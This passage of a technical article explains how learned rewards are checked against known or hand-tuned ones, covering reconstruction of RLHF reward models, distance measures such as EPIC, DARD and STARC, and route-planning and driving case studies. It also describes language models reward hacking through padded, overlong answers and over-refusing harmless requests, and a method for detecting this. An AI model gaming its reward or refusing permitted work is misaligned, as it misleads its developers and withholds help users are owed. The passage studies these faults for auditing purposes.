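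With a pit reward of +20, walking into the pit is worth 16.86, so it is optimal. The agent again walked into a pit in all ten runs, but this time it had learned its reward correctly, and the reward itself was misspecified. The two routes are equally good at a pit reward of 7.774.

An inverse method would be given the same behaviour in both cases. If it assumes exact optimality and keeps the other rewards at their written values, any pit reward above 7.774 fits. The second agent's written value of 20 is within that range, although 8 would fit the recordings equally well. The first agent's written value is 5, which is too low to fit, so the recovery test fails even if the fitting program works perfectly. If the first agent's reward were unknown, an analyst would wrongly conclude that its designers had made the pits too attractive.

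Jueng distinguishes the cases by computing the optimal policy under the written reward and comparing it with the agent's behaviour. The behaviour alone is not enough to tell them apart, and Jueng admits to first misreading the +5 case as reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way the designers did not want.

If an environment is too large for the optimal policy to be computed, the analyst can still look for a policy that earns more than the agent under the written reward. Here, a scripted walk to the goal would show that the agent is suboptimal, since the walk is worth 6.38 and the agent's route is worth 4.00. The analyst should then train the agent for longer or with more exploration before using it in the test. Failing to find a better policy is some reassurance, but it doesn't prove that the agent is optimal.

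After 50,000 episodes of training with the original rewards, the agent's preferred action was optimal in 98.5% of states on average. The errors were in rarely visited states far from the start. Starting the recordings in unusual places to get more varied data will therefore capture more of these errors.

### Language models trained on a known reward

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, to predict which responses people prefer, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Researchers who choose the reward model themselves can test whether an inverse method reconstructs it from the language model's responses. The reward model has no list of named weights to compare, so the researchers compare the scores that the original and reconstructed rewards give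 the same text, or train a new language model on the reconstructed reward and compare its behaviour with that of the original language model.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They then fitted a linear reward to the models' internal representations of text so that responses from after the training scored higher than those from before it. The fitted rewards correctly classified 84.15% of sentences as toxic or non-toxic for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one.

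The fitted rewards did slightly better on this task than the known reward. An exact copy of the known reward would have made the same mistakes, so these figures measure how well the fitted rewards detect toxicity, not how closely they match the known reward.

In some runs the original RLHF barely changed the model's toxicity, and the accuracy of the smaller model's fitted reward fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. As in the pit example with a reward of +5, the problem was that the model's behaviour did not reflect the reward used to train it. The low accuracy was a useful warning, but Joselowitz and colleagues could calculate it only because they had sentences already labelled as toxic or non-toxic.

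They also trained new models on the fitted rewards. For the smaller model, the probability of a toxic response was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after training on the known reward and 6.2% after training on a good fitted reward. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The match for the larger model is much less impressive because training on the known reward had hardly changed it.

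Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used a Bayesian version of the approach on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each test pair contained one response from before the training and one from after it. The fitted reward should score the later response higher, and it did.

| Known reward | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Low toxicity | 75.2% | 77.3% |
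| Helpfulness | 72.5% | 72.9% |

Training doesn't improve every response, so even a perfectly reconstructed reward might not score the later response higher 100% of the time. The fair standard is how often the known reward scores it higher.

Bou and colleagues fed the data to the method in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed every time, which they interpret as evidence that the reward became less ambiguous, but a narrow posterior can still be wrong. Their approximation also treats the weights as independent, so it misrepresents the uncertainty about the weights of near-duplicate features.

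Training new models on the fitted rewards was more informative. A model trained on the first round's reward learned to produce harmless but useless fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote coherent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the known reward. Accuracy on the recorded pairs would not have predicted this difference, since it was 76.0% for a single-round fit and 75.2% for the five-round fit. A reward can rank recorded responses well and still give high scores to bad responses that were not recorded.

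### Reconstructing five reward models

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive of these tests in *IR³*. They started from the language model Llama-2-7B, used five known reward models and repeated each experiment with three random seeds. For each prompt, they sampled one response from the model after RLHF and four from the model before it, then trained a network to score the RLHF model's response highest.

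The method relies on a standard result about RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the training reaches its optimum, then for each response τ to a prompt x

P_after(τ | x) = P_before(τ | x) × exp(R(x, τ)/β) / Z(x)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, so it plays the opposite role to the β used earlier. Taking logarithms shows that the reward divided by β equals the log of how many times more likely the response became, plus a constant for that prompt. The constant cancels when the program compares responses to the same prompt, so the program never has to compute Z. Without Z, we cannot use the reconstructed reward to compare responses to different prompts.

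The table compares each reconstructed reward with the known one. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred a model trained on the reconstructed reward over the original RLHF model, so 50% would mean no overall preference.

| Known reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Overlap in the top 10% | Wins for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% | 48.5% |
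| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% | 45.8% |

The correlation of 0.89 in the paper's abstract is the highest of the five, and the average is 0.86. That average is still good evidence that the method recovers much of the known reward. The overlap in the top 10% is especially useful because a model trained on a flawed reward will learn to produce the responses with the highest scores.

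The evidence from the new models' behaviour is harder to interpret. In one comparison, the new model recovered 94% of the original's improvement in known reward, but closed only about half the gap between the untrained and trained models' response probabilities. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses without building a separate reward network, did better on both measures. Copying the behaviour well is therefore only indirect evidence that the reconstructed reward is accurate.

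Beigi and colleagues also used the reconstructed rewards to detect reward hacking. A second network breaks each score into contributions from many features, which people can interpret by reading the responses that activate them. The researchers supply examples of hacked responses, and the program flags features that contribute an unusually large amount to those examples' scores. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the flagged features included repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats.

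The flagged features gave a randomly chosen hacked response a higher score than a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the kind of hacking. The original reward score did so 68% to 72% of the time, and simple rules such as measuring length did so 58% to 79% of the time. In another experiment, penalising the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, which suggests that these features influenced the model's behaviour.

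IR³ needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking. The reconstructed reward shows what the training encouraged, but people have to decide which parts of it are faults. The original reward score and the simple rules did not use these labels, so the comparison favours IR³. A classifier trained on the same labels would have been a fairer baseline.

### From a known reward to an unknown one

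Passing the recovery test makes bugs, unit errors and too little data less likely explanations for a difference between the human weights and the hand-designed ones. The method may still fail to recover what people want, because the analyst built the test agent to pursue a single reward made up entirely of the listed features and to follow the assumed rule of choice. People may respond to other things or depart from that rule.

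In the tailgating example, the method would pass this test. An agent trained on the simulator's speed term isn't penalized for following closely, so the fit would return the term's weight of 0.4 on every road. But for the human driver on the busy road, the same program would still return 0.1 instead of 0.4.

The analyst can make the test more demanding by deliberately breaking the method's assumptions. In this example, the analyst could train an agent that also has a weight of −0.6 on close following, then fit its behaviour without that feature. The error in the recovered speed weight shows how much such an omission could distort the estimate. The test can't show whether real drivers care about following distance, or about something nobody has thought of.

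A similar test shows whether the audit can detect a real difference. Suppose the simulator's rate is 2.5 and we record agents whose true rate is 2.0. The fitted rate falls outside the 95% range for agents with a rate of 2.5 only about three times in ten with a hundred choices, but almost always with a thousand. If an audit of a hundred drivers finds no clear difference, it may have had too few drivers to detect one.

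An analyst who doesn't know a language model's reward can still test whether the reconstructed reward predicts new responses and whether training on it reproduces the model's behaviour. Neither test can distinguish a faulty reward from incomplete training. If the reconstructed reward favours long answers, the original reward model may have favoured them too, or the language model may have learned to write longer answers because they raised its score, but never learned to write short answers that would have scored higher. Finding out requires scoring good short answers with the original reward model, which developers may still have but an outside auditor may not.

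## Measuring the difference from the environment reward

Once the method has passed the recovery test, the analyst can compare the weights fitted to human drivers with those in the environment reward. Suppose the simulator's reward gives speed gain a weight of 1 and hard braking a weight of −0.5, a much smaller penalty than in the recovery test. The weights fitted to the hundred drivers are 1.10 and −2.20, so the two rewards score the manoeuvres as follows.

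| Manoeuvre | Environment reward | Fitted reward | Drivers who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 1.5 | 0 | 20 |
| Follow | 1.0 | 1.10 | 60 |
| Slow lane | 0 | 0 | 20 |

There are many ways to turn the gap between the two reward columns into a number, and each can miss something important.

### Signs and trade-off rates

The quickest check is whether each weight has the same sign in both rewards. The simulator's reward passes, since speed has a positive weight and hard braking a negative weight in both. Overtaking still ranks first under the simulator's reward, while following ranks first under the drivers' weights.

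The trade-off rates show why. One hard braking cancels half a unit of speed gain in the simulator's reward and two units in the fitted reward, so the rates differ by a factor of four. As before, following is best only if the rate is above 1. The simulator's rate of 0.5 is below that threshold, and the drivers' rate of 2 is above it, as is the entire 95% interval for the drivers' rate (1.4 to 2.6). Which side of the threshold each rate is on matters more than the factor between them. For example, rates of 2 and 8 also differ by a factor of four, but following is best under both.

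With more features, the analyst can express every weight in units of one reference feature, as Ziebart and colleagues did with seconds of interstate driving. The reference feature should be one whose weight the data determine well, because dividing by a weight near zero makes all the rates unstable.

The angle between the two lists of weights is a poor substitute for ratios because it depends on the units of measurement. The cosine of that angle is 0.80 here, which looks like fairly good agreement, but it rises to 0.99 if the analyst measures speed gain in units a tenth as large, even though neither reward changes.

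### Testing the default weights as a hypothesis

The analyst can also measure how well the environment reward explains the drivers' choices. The overall scale of its weights is arbitrary, so the fair test keeps the rate at 0.5 and fits only β, the sharpness of choice.

1. Under Boltzmann choice, the probabilities of overtaking, following and taking the slow lane are proportional to e^(1.5β), e^β and 1.
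2. The best β makes the model's average reward equal the drivers' average, which is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.9. This happens at β = 0.176.
3. The probabilities are then about 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29.
4. The log-likelihood of the hundred choices is 20 ln 0.373 + 60 ln 0.341 + 20 ln 0.286 = −109.3.
5. With both weights free, the model reproduces the drivers' shares exactly, and the log-likelihood is 40 ln 0.2 + 60 ln 0.6 = −95.0.
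6. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference, or 28.5.

The free model has two adjustable parameters and the restricted model has only β, so the statistic has one degree of freedom. If the drivers' true rate were 0.5, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of samples and 28.5 in about one sample in ten million.

Giving each manoeuvre a probability of one third yields a log-likelihood of −109.9. The environment reward therefore predicts these drivers hardly better than a random guess, which is why the best β is so low. Leaving β at 1 instead of fitting it lowers the log-likelihood to −120.4, and the statistic then partly measures the arbitrary scale of the simulator's weights.

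A simulator with a rate of 2.5, which is inside the drivers' interval, gives a statistic of only 1.9. With very large samples, however, the test can reject a rate because of a difference that hardly matters. If 10,000 drivers chose in the same proportions, a simulator with a rate of 1.9 would give a statistic of 13.3. That is strong evidence of a difference, even though following would still be comfortably the best manoeuvre.

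The calculation also treats every choice as independent, so using several clips from each driver inflates the statistic. The test assumes the default weights, the two features and Boltzmann choice together, so a rejection could mean that any of the three is wrong.

### Comparing returns and policies

Some measures compare the scores that two rewards give the same trajectories. The correlation between the two rewards over the three manoeuvres is 0.19. Researchers often convert a correlation ρ into the Pearson distance

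D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for perfect agreement, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect opposition. Here it is 0.64.

The correlation depends heavily on which trajectories the analyst includes. On the road with the solid line, the only options are following and the slow lane. Both rewards favour following, so the correlation is exactly 1. Adding obviously bad options also raises the correlation. If a fourth manoeuvre is overtaking with a collision, and both rewards subtract 10 for the collision, the correlation rises to 0.99. Yet ordinary overtaking still scores highest under the simulator's reward, and following still scores highest under the drivers' weights.

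Regret measures that disagreement directly. An agent that maximises the environment reward will overtake, which scores 1.10 less than following under the fitted weights, the entire gap between their best and worst manoeuvres. An agent that maximises the fitted reward will follow, which scores 0.5 less than overtaking under the environment reward, a third of the gap between that reward's best and worst manoeuvres.

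The figure for the first direction estimates what people would lose if somebody deployed an agent trained in the simulator, assuming the fitted weights are right. The figure for the second measures how much the simulator penalises the manoeuvre people like best.

Computing only one of the two regrets can hide a problem. Suppose a simulator penalised hard braking and ignored speed. Following and the slow lane would tie for best, so following would have no regret under the simulator's reward. But an agent trained in that simulator might just as well take the slow lane, which would have a regret of 1.10 under the fitted weights.

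In larger environments, the analyst has to train agents to find the best policies. Yu, Wan and colleagues point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the results then depend on the training algorithm and chance as well as the rewards, and they advise combining several kinds of evaluation.

A reward that gives low regret in one environment may also not do so in another. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks A first, then C, then B. An agent with this reward correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

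### EPIC

A distance computed from the rewards needs no trained agents, but potential shaping can distort it. When all trajectories start in the same state and run long enough under discounting, shaping changes every return by the same amount, so the correlation between returns stays the same. If starting states differ, the change can vary between trajectories and alter the correlation. Suppose half the drives begin on a slip road and half on the main road, with all three manoeuvres equally common in each half, and shaping adds 10 to the return of every drive from the slip road. The correlation between the environment reward and its shaped copy is then 0.12. Their Pearson distance is 0.66, which is larger than the distance between the environment reward and the drivers' reward.

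Gleave and colleagues' solution, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), has two steps. The first, canonicalisation, converts all rewards that differ only by shaping into the same reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions that the program draws at random, with S and S′ drawn independently. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The term for leaving s′ cancels the part of the shaping that depends on s′ in the same way, and the last term removes any constant added to all rewards.

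The second step takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale, so two rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping have an EPIC distance of 0. Gleave and colleagues tested this on a simulated mass moving along a line. The EPIC distance between two equivalent rewards was below 0.001, while the distance based on the correlation of returns was 0.56. A third method, which searches for the closest equivalent versions of the two rewards, took 31 hours and gave a distance of 0.58.

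They also proved that EPIC limits regret. If π_A and π_B are the best policies under rewards R_A and R_B, the regret of following π_B under R_A is at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ D_EPIC / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖ is the typical size of the reward and K is a limit on how much more often the two policies make any transition than the coverage distribution does. The same bound holds with A and B exchanged, so a small distance limits the regret in both directions.

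The bound is very loose in practice. With 100 states, five actions and uniform coverage, K can be as large as 50,000. At γ = 0.95, the bound then multiplies the distance by 16 million times the reward's typical size. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy's return can fall more than 40 below the optimum, so the bound may rule nothing out unless the distance is below a few millionths. Experiments are therefore needed to show that ordinary EPIC distances are informative.

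The main experiment used a maze in which a ball must get round a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues measured the distance of several rewards from the true one, using transitions from random behaviour, an expert and a mixture of the two. They also trained new policies on each reward and scored them with the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Score of the trained policy |
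|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial inverse method, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial inverse method, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, a low distance went with a good policy whichever transitions the researchers used. The same was true in a second maze with the wall moved. The adversarial results are a warning for inverse reinforcement learning, because the policies trained alongside these two rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, and an analyst who looked only at those policies would have thought the rewards were good.

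Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward to make the distance measures fail. It equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The expert never goes there, so the distance computed from the expert's transitions is almost zero, even though the reward trains a very bad policy. An analyst doing an audit usually has little data besides expert recordings, and should therefore add random or deliberately odd driving from the simulator before computing any distance.

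### DARD and STARC

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it scores transitions that can't happen, such as a robot teleporting across a room. Gleave and colleagues chose this because a transition that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward was never trained on such transitions, so its values there may be arbitrary. Linear rewards can have the same problem. If a program calculates speed from positions, a car that jumps 500 metres in a second has a speed of 500 m/s, and a few such transitions could dominate the correlation.

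Their alternative, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the structure of EPIC but draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. Only the last term may involve impossible transitions, because S″ may not be reachable from S′, though the two states are usually close. In simulations of several agents navigating together and of a robot arm, Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD was significantly better than EPIC at predicting the performance of policies trained on learned rewards.

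*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison. Each one canonicalises both rewards, divides each by its size, and takes the distance between the results. The canonicalisation has to remove shaping and also differences in how rewards spread the same average over next states, which EPIC and DARD leave in. The earlier penalties per crash and per risky manoeuvre differ only in this second way, so the distance between them should be zero.

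Their main example of a suitable canonicalisation, value-adjusted levelling, is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V gives the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The result is how much better action a is than what that policy does on average in state s. The two-stage version of the running example shows the effect, with a random policy and no discounting. The shaped copy adds 5 for staying in the faster lane and subtracts 5 afterwards.

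| Action | Environment reward | Shaped copy | Fitted reward | Levelled environment reward, either version | Levelled fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the faster lane | 1 | 6 | 1.10 | 0.625 | 0.27 |
| Take the slow lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.625 | −0.27 |
| Follow, after staying | 0 | −5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| Overtake, after staying | 0.5 | −4.5 | −1.10 | 0.25 | −0.55 |

The two versions of the environment reward look quite different but become identical after levelling. Dividing each levelled column by its length gives a Euclidean distance of 1.35 between the recovered and environment rewards, where 0 means the same ranking of policies and 2 means opposite rewards. In the levelled columns, both rewards favour staying in the faster lane but differ in what they favour next.

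If we treat the three manoeuvres as a single choice, the distance is 1.27, twice the Pearson distance of 0.64. The drivers and rewards are the same under both descriptions of the task, so distances are comparable only within one description.

A distance in this family is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove bounds in both directions. Let J₁ and J₂ be the values of a policy under the two rewards, and suppose the second reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. Then

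J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

where d is the distance and U is a constant for the environment. There is also a constant L such that, for some such pair of policies, the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

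These worst cases include policies that nobody would choose. If the simulator's rate were 10, following would be best under both rewards, but the distance in the single-choice version would still be 0.91 because the rewards differ greatly in how bad they make overtaking compared with the slow lane. An analyst who only wants to know whether the best behaviour changes should also look at regret.

Skalse and colleagues make two main criticisms of EPIC. First, its bound measures the loss relative to the size of the reward, when it should be relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. A policy could therefore be nearly as bad as the worst one and still be within the bound. Second, EPIC has no lower bound, so two rewards can be some distance apart and still rank every policy identically.

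They show that DARD also lacks a lower bound on regret. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed loop whatever the agent does, so all policies are equally good, yet two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions still have a positive distance. DARD's canonicalisation can also change a reward by more than shaping, so the canonical reward may rank policies differently from the original. No one has proved an upper bound on regret for DARD either.

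The first criticism of EPIC is convincing, but the second partly reflects a difference in purpose. Gleave and colleagues had already explained that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment. That suits an audit of one simulator, while EPIC is better if the reward will later be used to train cars under different conditions.

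Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. They calculated each measure's correlation with the regret between optimal policies.

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with levelling | 0.856 |
| STARC with levelling, using sums of absolute differences | 0.873 |

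Levelling beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 otherwise identical measures. The comparison with DARD is less informative. The researchers generated these rewards themselves, so the values on impossible transitions were no less reliable than the others, and the comparison did not test DARD's main advantage.

Sampling makes distance estimates less accurate in larger environments. In a robot-arm task with continuous movements, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but an analyst who knew only the figure of 0.90 would report a large difference between equivalent rewards. Measuring the distance between the environment reward and a shaped copy of it gives a realistic baseline for equivalent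 rewards.

### Comparing rankings

Rankings avoid some of these problems because they ignore the size of the rewards altogether. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient, which compares how two sources rank pairs of trajectories. Usually one source is a person and the other a reward, but both can be rewards. The formula is

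(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that both sources rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank oppositely. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in one source, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the other. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

In the running example, the environment and fitted rewards both rank following above the slow lane, but they rank overtaking and following in opposite orders. Only the fitted reward ties overtaking with the slow lane. P and Q are both 1, so the coefficient is 0. If one driver had overtaken instead of taking the slow lane, the tie would break and the coefficient would be 0.33. The opposite switch would make it −0.33. With few trajectories, the coefficient is therefore very sensitive to near-ties.

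The coefficient also counts all disagreements equally. Muslimani and colleagues describe a driving reward that gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes is worth 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, although most people would rather stay parked. The reward orders the other five pairs of these four options correctly, so the coefficient is 0.67. A reward whose only mistake was to rank a guaranteed crash above a 10% risk of one would also score 0.67.

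The coefficient is useful for an audit because the analyst can compare the environment reward with people's own rankings without fitting weights or assuming a demonstrator model. In tasks that continue indefinitely, shaping doesn't affect the coefficient as long as the two sides of each pair have the same distribution of starting states. In Muslimani and colleagues' simple grid task, coefficients computed from 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with those computed from 1,200.

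The researchers tested the coefficient on 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who had to pick the better of two rewards. They chose the reward that trained better policies 93% of the time with the coefficient and 65% of the time without it. However, the researchers used the task's own performance score both to rank the trajectories and to decide which choices were correct. The result shows that people can use the coefficient when the rankings behind it are reliable.

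Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of a lunar landing task, using preferences from a person who had watched the landings. Rewards tuned with the coefficient trained agents that landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for rewards tuned without it. The groups had six and five people, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

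They also developed Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that a program can maximise to learn weights. It replaces each agreement or disagreement with tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the preferred and rejected trajectories and α sets how sharply the score responds to the difference. In the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, they labelled 1,429 pairs of drives by lap time and used Soft-TAC to learn the weight on progress along the track, keeping the other weights at their defaults. The learned weight was 7.0, compared with the default of 1.0. Agents trained with the new weight averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, 5.3 seconds less than agents trained with the default.

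The usual fit, which assumes Boltzmann choice between the two drives, returned a progress weight of 0.5 from the same labels. That is half the default, whereas Soft-TAC's weight was seven times the default. Muslimani and colleagues attribute the gap to pairs that the reward ranked wrongly. In the usual fit, those pairs cancelled the influence of the rest, while Soft-TAC largely ignores a pair once the reward gets it badly wrong. The lap times favour the larger weight only if the goal is the fastest possible lap. From preferences for timid driving, both methods learned a collision penalty above the default of 0.5, with Soft-TAC returning 2.4 and the usual fit 0.8.

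## What learned weights have shown about hand-tuned rewards

Several research teams have fitted rewards to human behaviour in tasks that already had a reward written or tuned by hand. Knox and colleagues examined published driving rewards to find their flaws, but most of these teams wanted a better planner or better predictions of what people do, so they scored each reward by how closely it reproduced recorded behaviour. A poor score shows that the hand-made reward describes people badly. It is evidence against the reward itself only if the designers wanted the system to behave as people do, which most of the researchers assumed.

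### Routes in Google Maps

The largest comparison is in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023), which fitted route-choice rewards to users' trips, with 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation. One baseline chose the route with the shortest predicted travel time, and the other added hand-tuned penalties to travel time for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

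They fitted several kinds of reward. The linear one puts weights on features such as distance, surface, speed limit and road type, and the neural network can combine features in more complicated ways. A third kind keeps the hand-tuned reward and adds a separate correction for every road segment. The table gives results for nine cities, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham, from the fitting method that worked best overall. This method assumes that travellers consider all routes over the next few segments but only the best route after that, so it lies between the maximum entropy model and Ramachandran and Amir's. Overlap is the number of segments that the predicted and real routes share, divided by the number that appear in either.

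| Reward | Car routes matched exactly | Car overlap | Two-wheeler routes matched exactly | Two-wheeler overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40.3% | 65.7% | 45.1% | 70.5% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% | 44.8% | 71.5% |
| Linear | 45.5% | 69.7% | 49.4% | 73.2% |
| Neural network | 46.3% | 69.6% | 50.0% | 73.4% |
| Correction for each segment | 49.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 75.2% |
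| Neural network and corrections | 50.3% | 70.9% | 55.6% | 75.9% |

For cars, the best learned reward matched 7.6 percentage points more routes than the hand-tuned one. The linear reward gained 2.8 of those points, but better weights may not explain all of that gain. Barnes and colleagues received the hand-tuned penalties as a finished formula and could not see all the features behind them, so the linear reward may include terms that the original lacked. The linear reward's weights could also differ between regions.

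The corrections for each segment achieved 6.5 of the 7.6 points without changing any of the hand-tuned weights. The two gains add up to more than the total because they come partly from fixing the same mistakes. Most of the improvement could therefore come from information about particular roads, which no reweighting of general features could supply. But these corrections are hard to interpret because they show which roads people take or avoid, not why.

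Fitting did not always beat hand-tuning. An older method, which fits a linear reward by maximising a margin, matched 42.4% of car routes, slightly fewer than the hand-tuned penalties did. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. The best learned reward raised exact matches by 18% relative to the hand-tuned one, but overlap by only 4%. One wrong turn spoils an exact match, and an average car trip covers about 100 segments.

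For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, the result also depends on the measure. Compared with travel time alone, the hand-tuned penalties lowered exact matches by 0.3 points but raised overlap by a point. With 360,000 test routes, the drop in exact matches is larger than chance would usually produce. Some penalties may suit cars better, since turning round is easier on a moped, but these figures don't show which penalties caused the drop.

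The trips came from people who were using the app's navigation at the time, so many of them were presumably following its suggestions. Their routes would then partly reflect the reward behind those suggestions, and the comparison would understate how much that reward differs from people's own preferences.

### A gate in Nottingham

Some of the largest corrections compensated for errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The hand-tuned reward penalised the road heavily and so favoured a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the fit gave the gated segment a large positive correction that cancelled the penalty. In Spokane, the map marked a stretch of road as drivable although flexible posts block it, and the fit gave that stretch a large penalty.

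Barnes and colleagues found the Spokane error, and a similar one in Syracuse, by looking at the largest corrections in each region. An auditor could do the same, although a few selected examples don't show how many large corrections are map errors. The Syracuse case is less clear, because that road is occasionally closed and a driver who finds it closed has to turn back.

The penalty for private roads may have been reasonable in Nottingham. The fault was in the value of the feature, but an analyst who compared only weights could easily blame the penalty. In an invented example, drivers give private roads a penalty of 5, and avoiding one means a detour that reduces reward by 2. Under Boltzmann choice, they take a private road about 5% of the time. If a road marked private is actually open, the penalty doesn't apply and they take it 88% of the time. When one in ten of the roads marked private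 is open, drivers take roads marked private 13% of the time overall, and a linear fit returns a penalty of 3.9. The analyst would conclude that drivers mind private roads less than they do, and might lower the penalty everywhere instead of correcting the map.

### Volkswagen's expert-tuned weights

*Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at Volkswagen, compared learned weights with those set by an engineer whose job was tuning planners. The planner in the study generates about 4,000 candidate trajectories at a time and picks the one with the highest reward among those that satisfy its built-in constraints. Seven of the reward's 12 features describe the car's motion, such as acceleration, jerk and the gap between its speed and a target speed. The others include distance from the lane centre and from the kerb.

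An expert had tuned one set of reward weights for a planner to use in general driving. Rosbach and colleagues used the maximum entropy method to fit separate weights to human driving on straight and curved roads, starting once from the expert's weights and once from random ones. On separate test roads, they then measured how far the planner's preferred trajectory was from the path the human drove.

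| Starting weights | Reduction in mean distance, straight road | Reduction in mean distance, curved road |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-tuned | 22% | 4% |
| Random | 73% | 43% |

The large reductions in the second row mostly reflect how badly the planner drove with random weights. The first row is the relevant one for an audit. On curves, the expert's weights already matched human driving almost as closely as the fitted ones. Learning also made the distance from human driving more consistent across planning cycles.

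Even the 22% figure may overstate the benefit of the learned weights, because Rosbach and colleagues fitted them to one type of road, while the expert's weights had to work on all of them. The test covered only static surroundings, with object recognition switched off, so it provides no evidence about how the planner should trade speed against distance from other cars. The results come from 944 planning cycles on the straight road and 369 on the curved one, but consecutive cycles are similar, so they amount to fewer independent observations.

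Rosbach and colleagues plot the expert's weights next to the learned ones, but they don't report the values in a table or discuss which weights changed. The published results show that learning brought the planner closer to human driving, but they don't show whether the expert had, for example, penalised jerk too heavily.

A follow-up, *Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019), gives a reason to be careful with such a comparison. It used 15 features and recordings from Hamburg that included sharp turns, stops at traffic lights and lane following. During training, a single set of weights reduced the expected distance from the human path by 60%, while a neural network that chose new weights for every planning cycle reduced it by 78%. On the test roads, the network did about as well as linear rewards fitted separately to each situation.

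The researchers explain that keeping to the lane centre matters on a straight road, but drivers should be free to deviate in a bend. A single weight has to be a compromise, so it can look too high next to a weight fitted to bends and too low next to one fitted to straight roads. A missing feature could also cause this pattern. If the reward measured distance from the line drivers prefer through a bend, one weight might work on both kinds of road. The follow-up had no expert-tuned baseline, so it doesn't show how good the engineer's compromise was.

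### A cost function that blocked open paths

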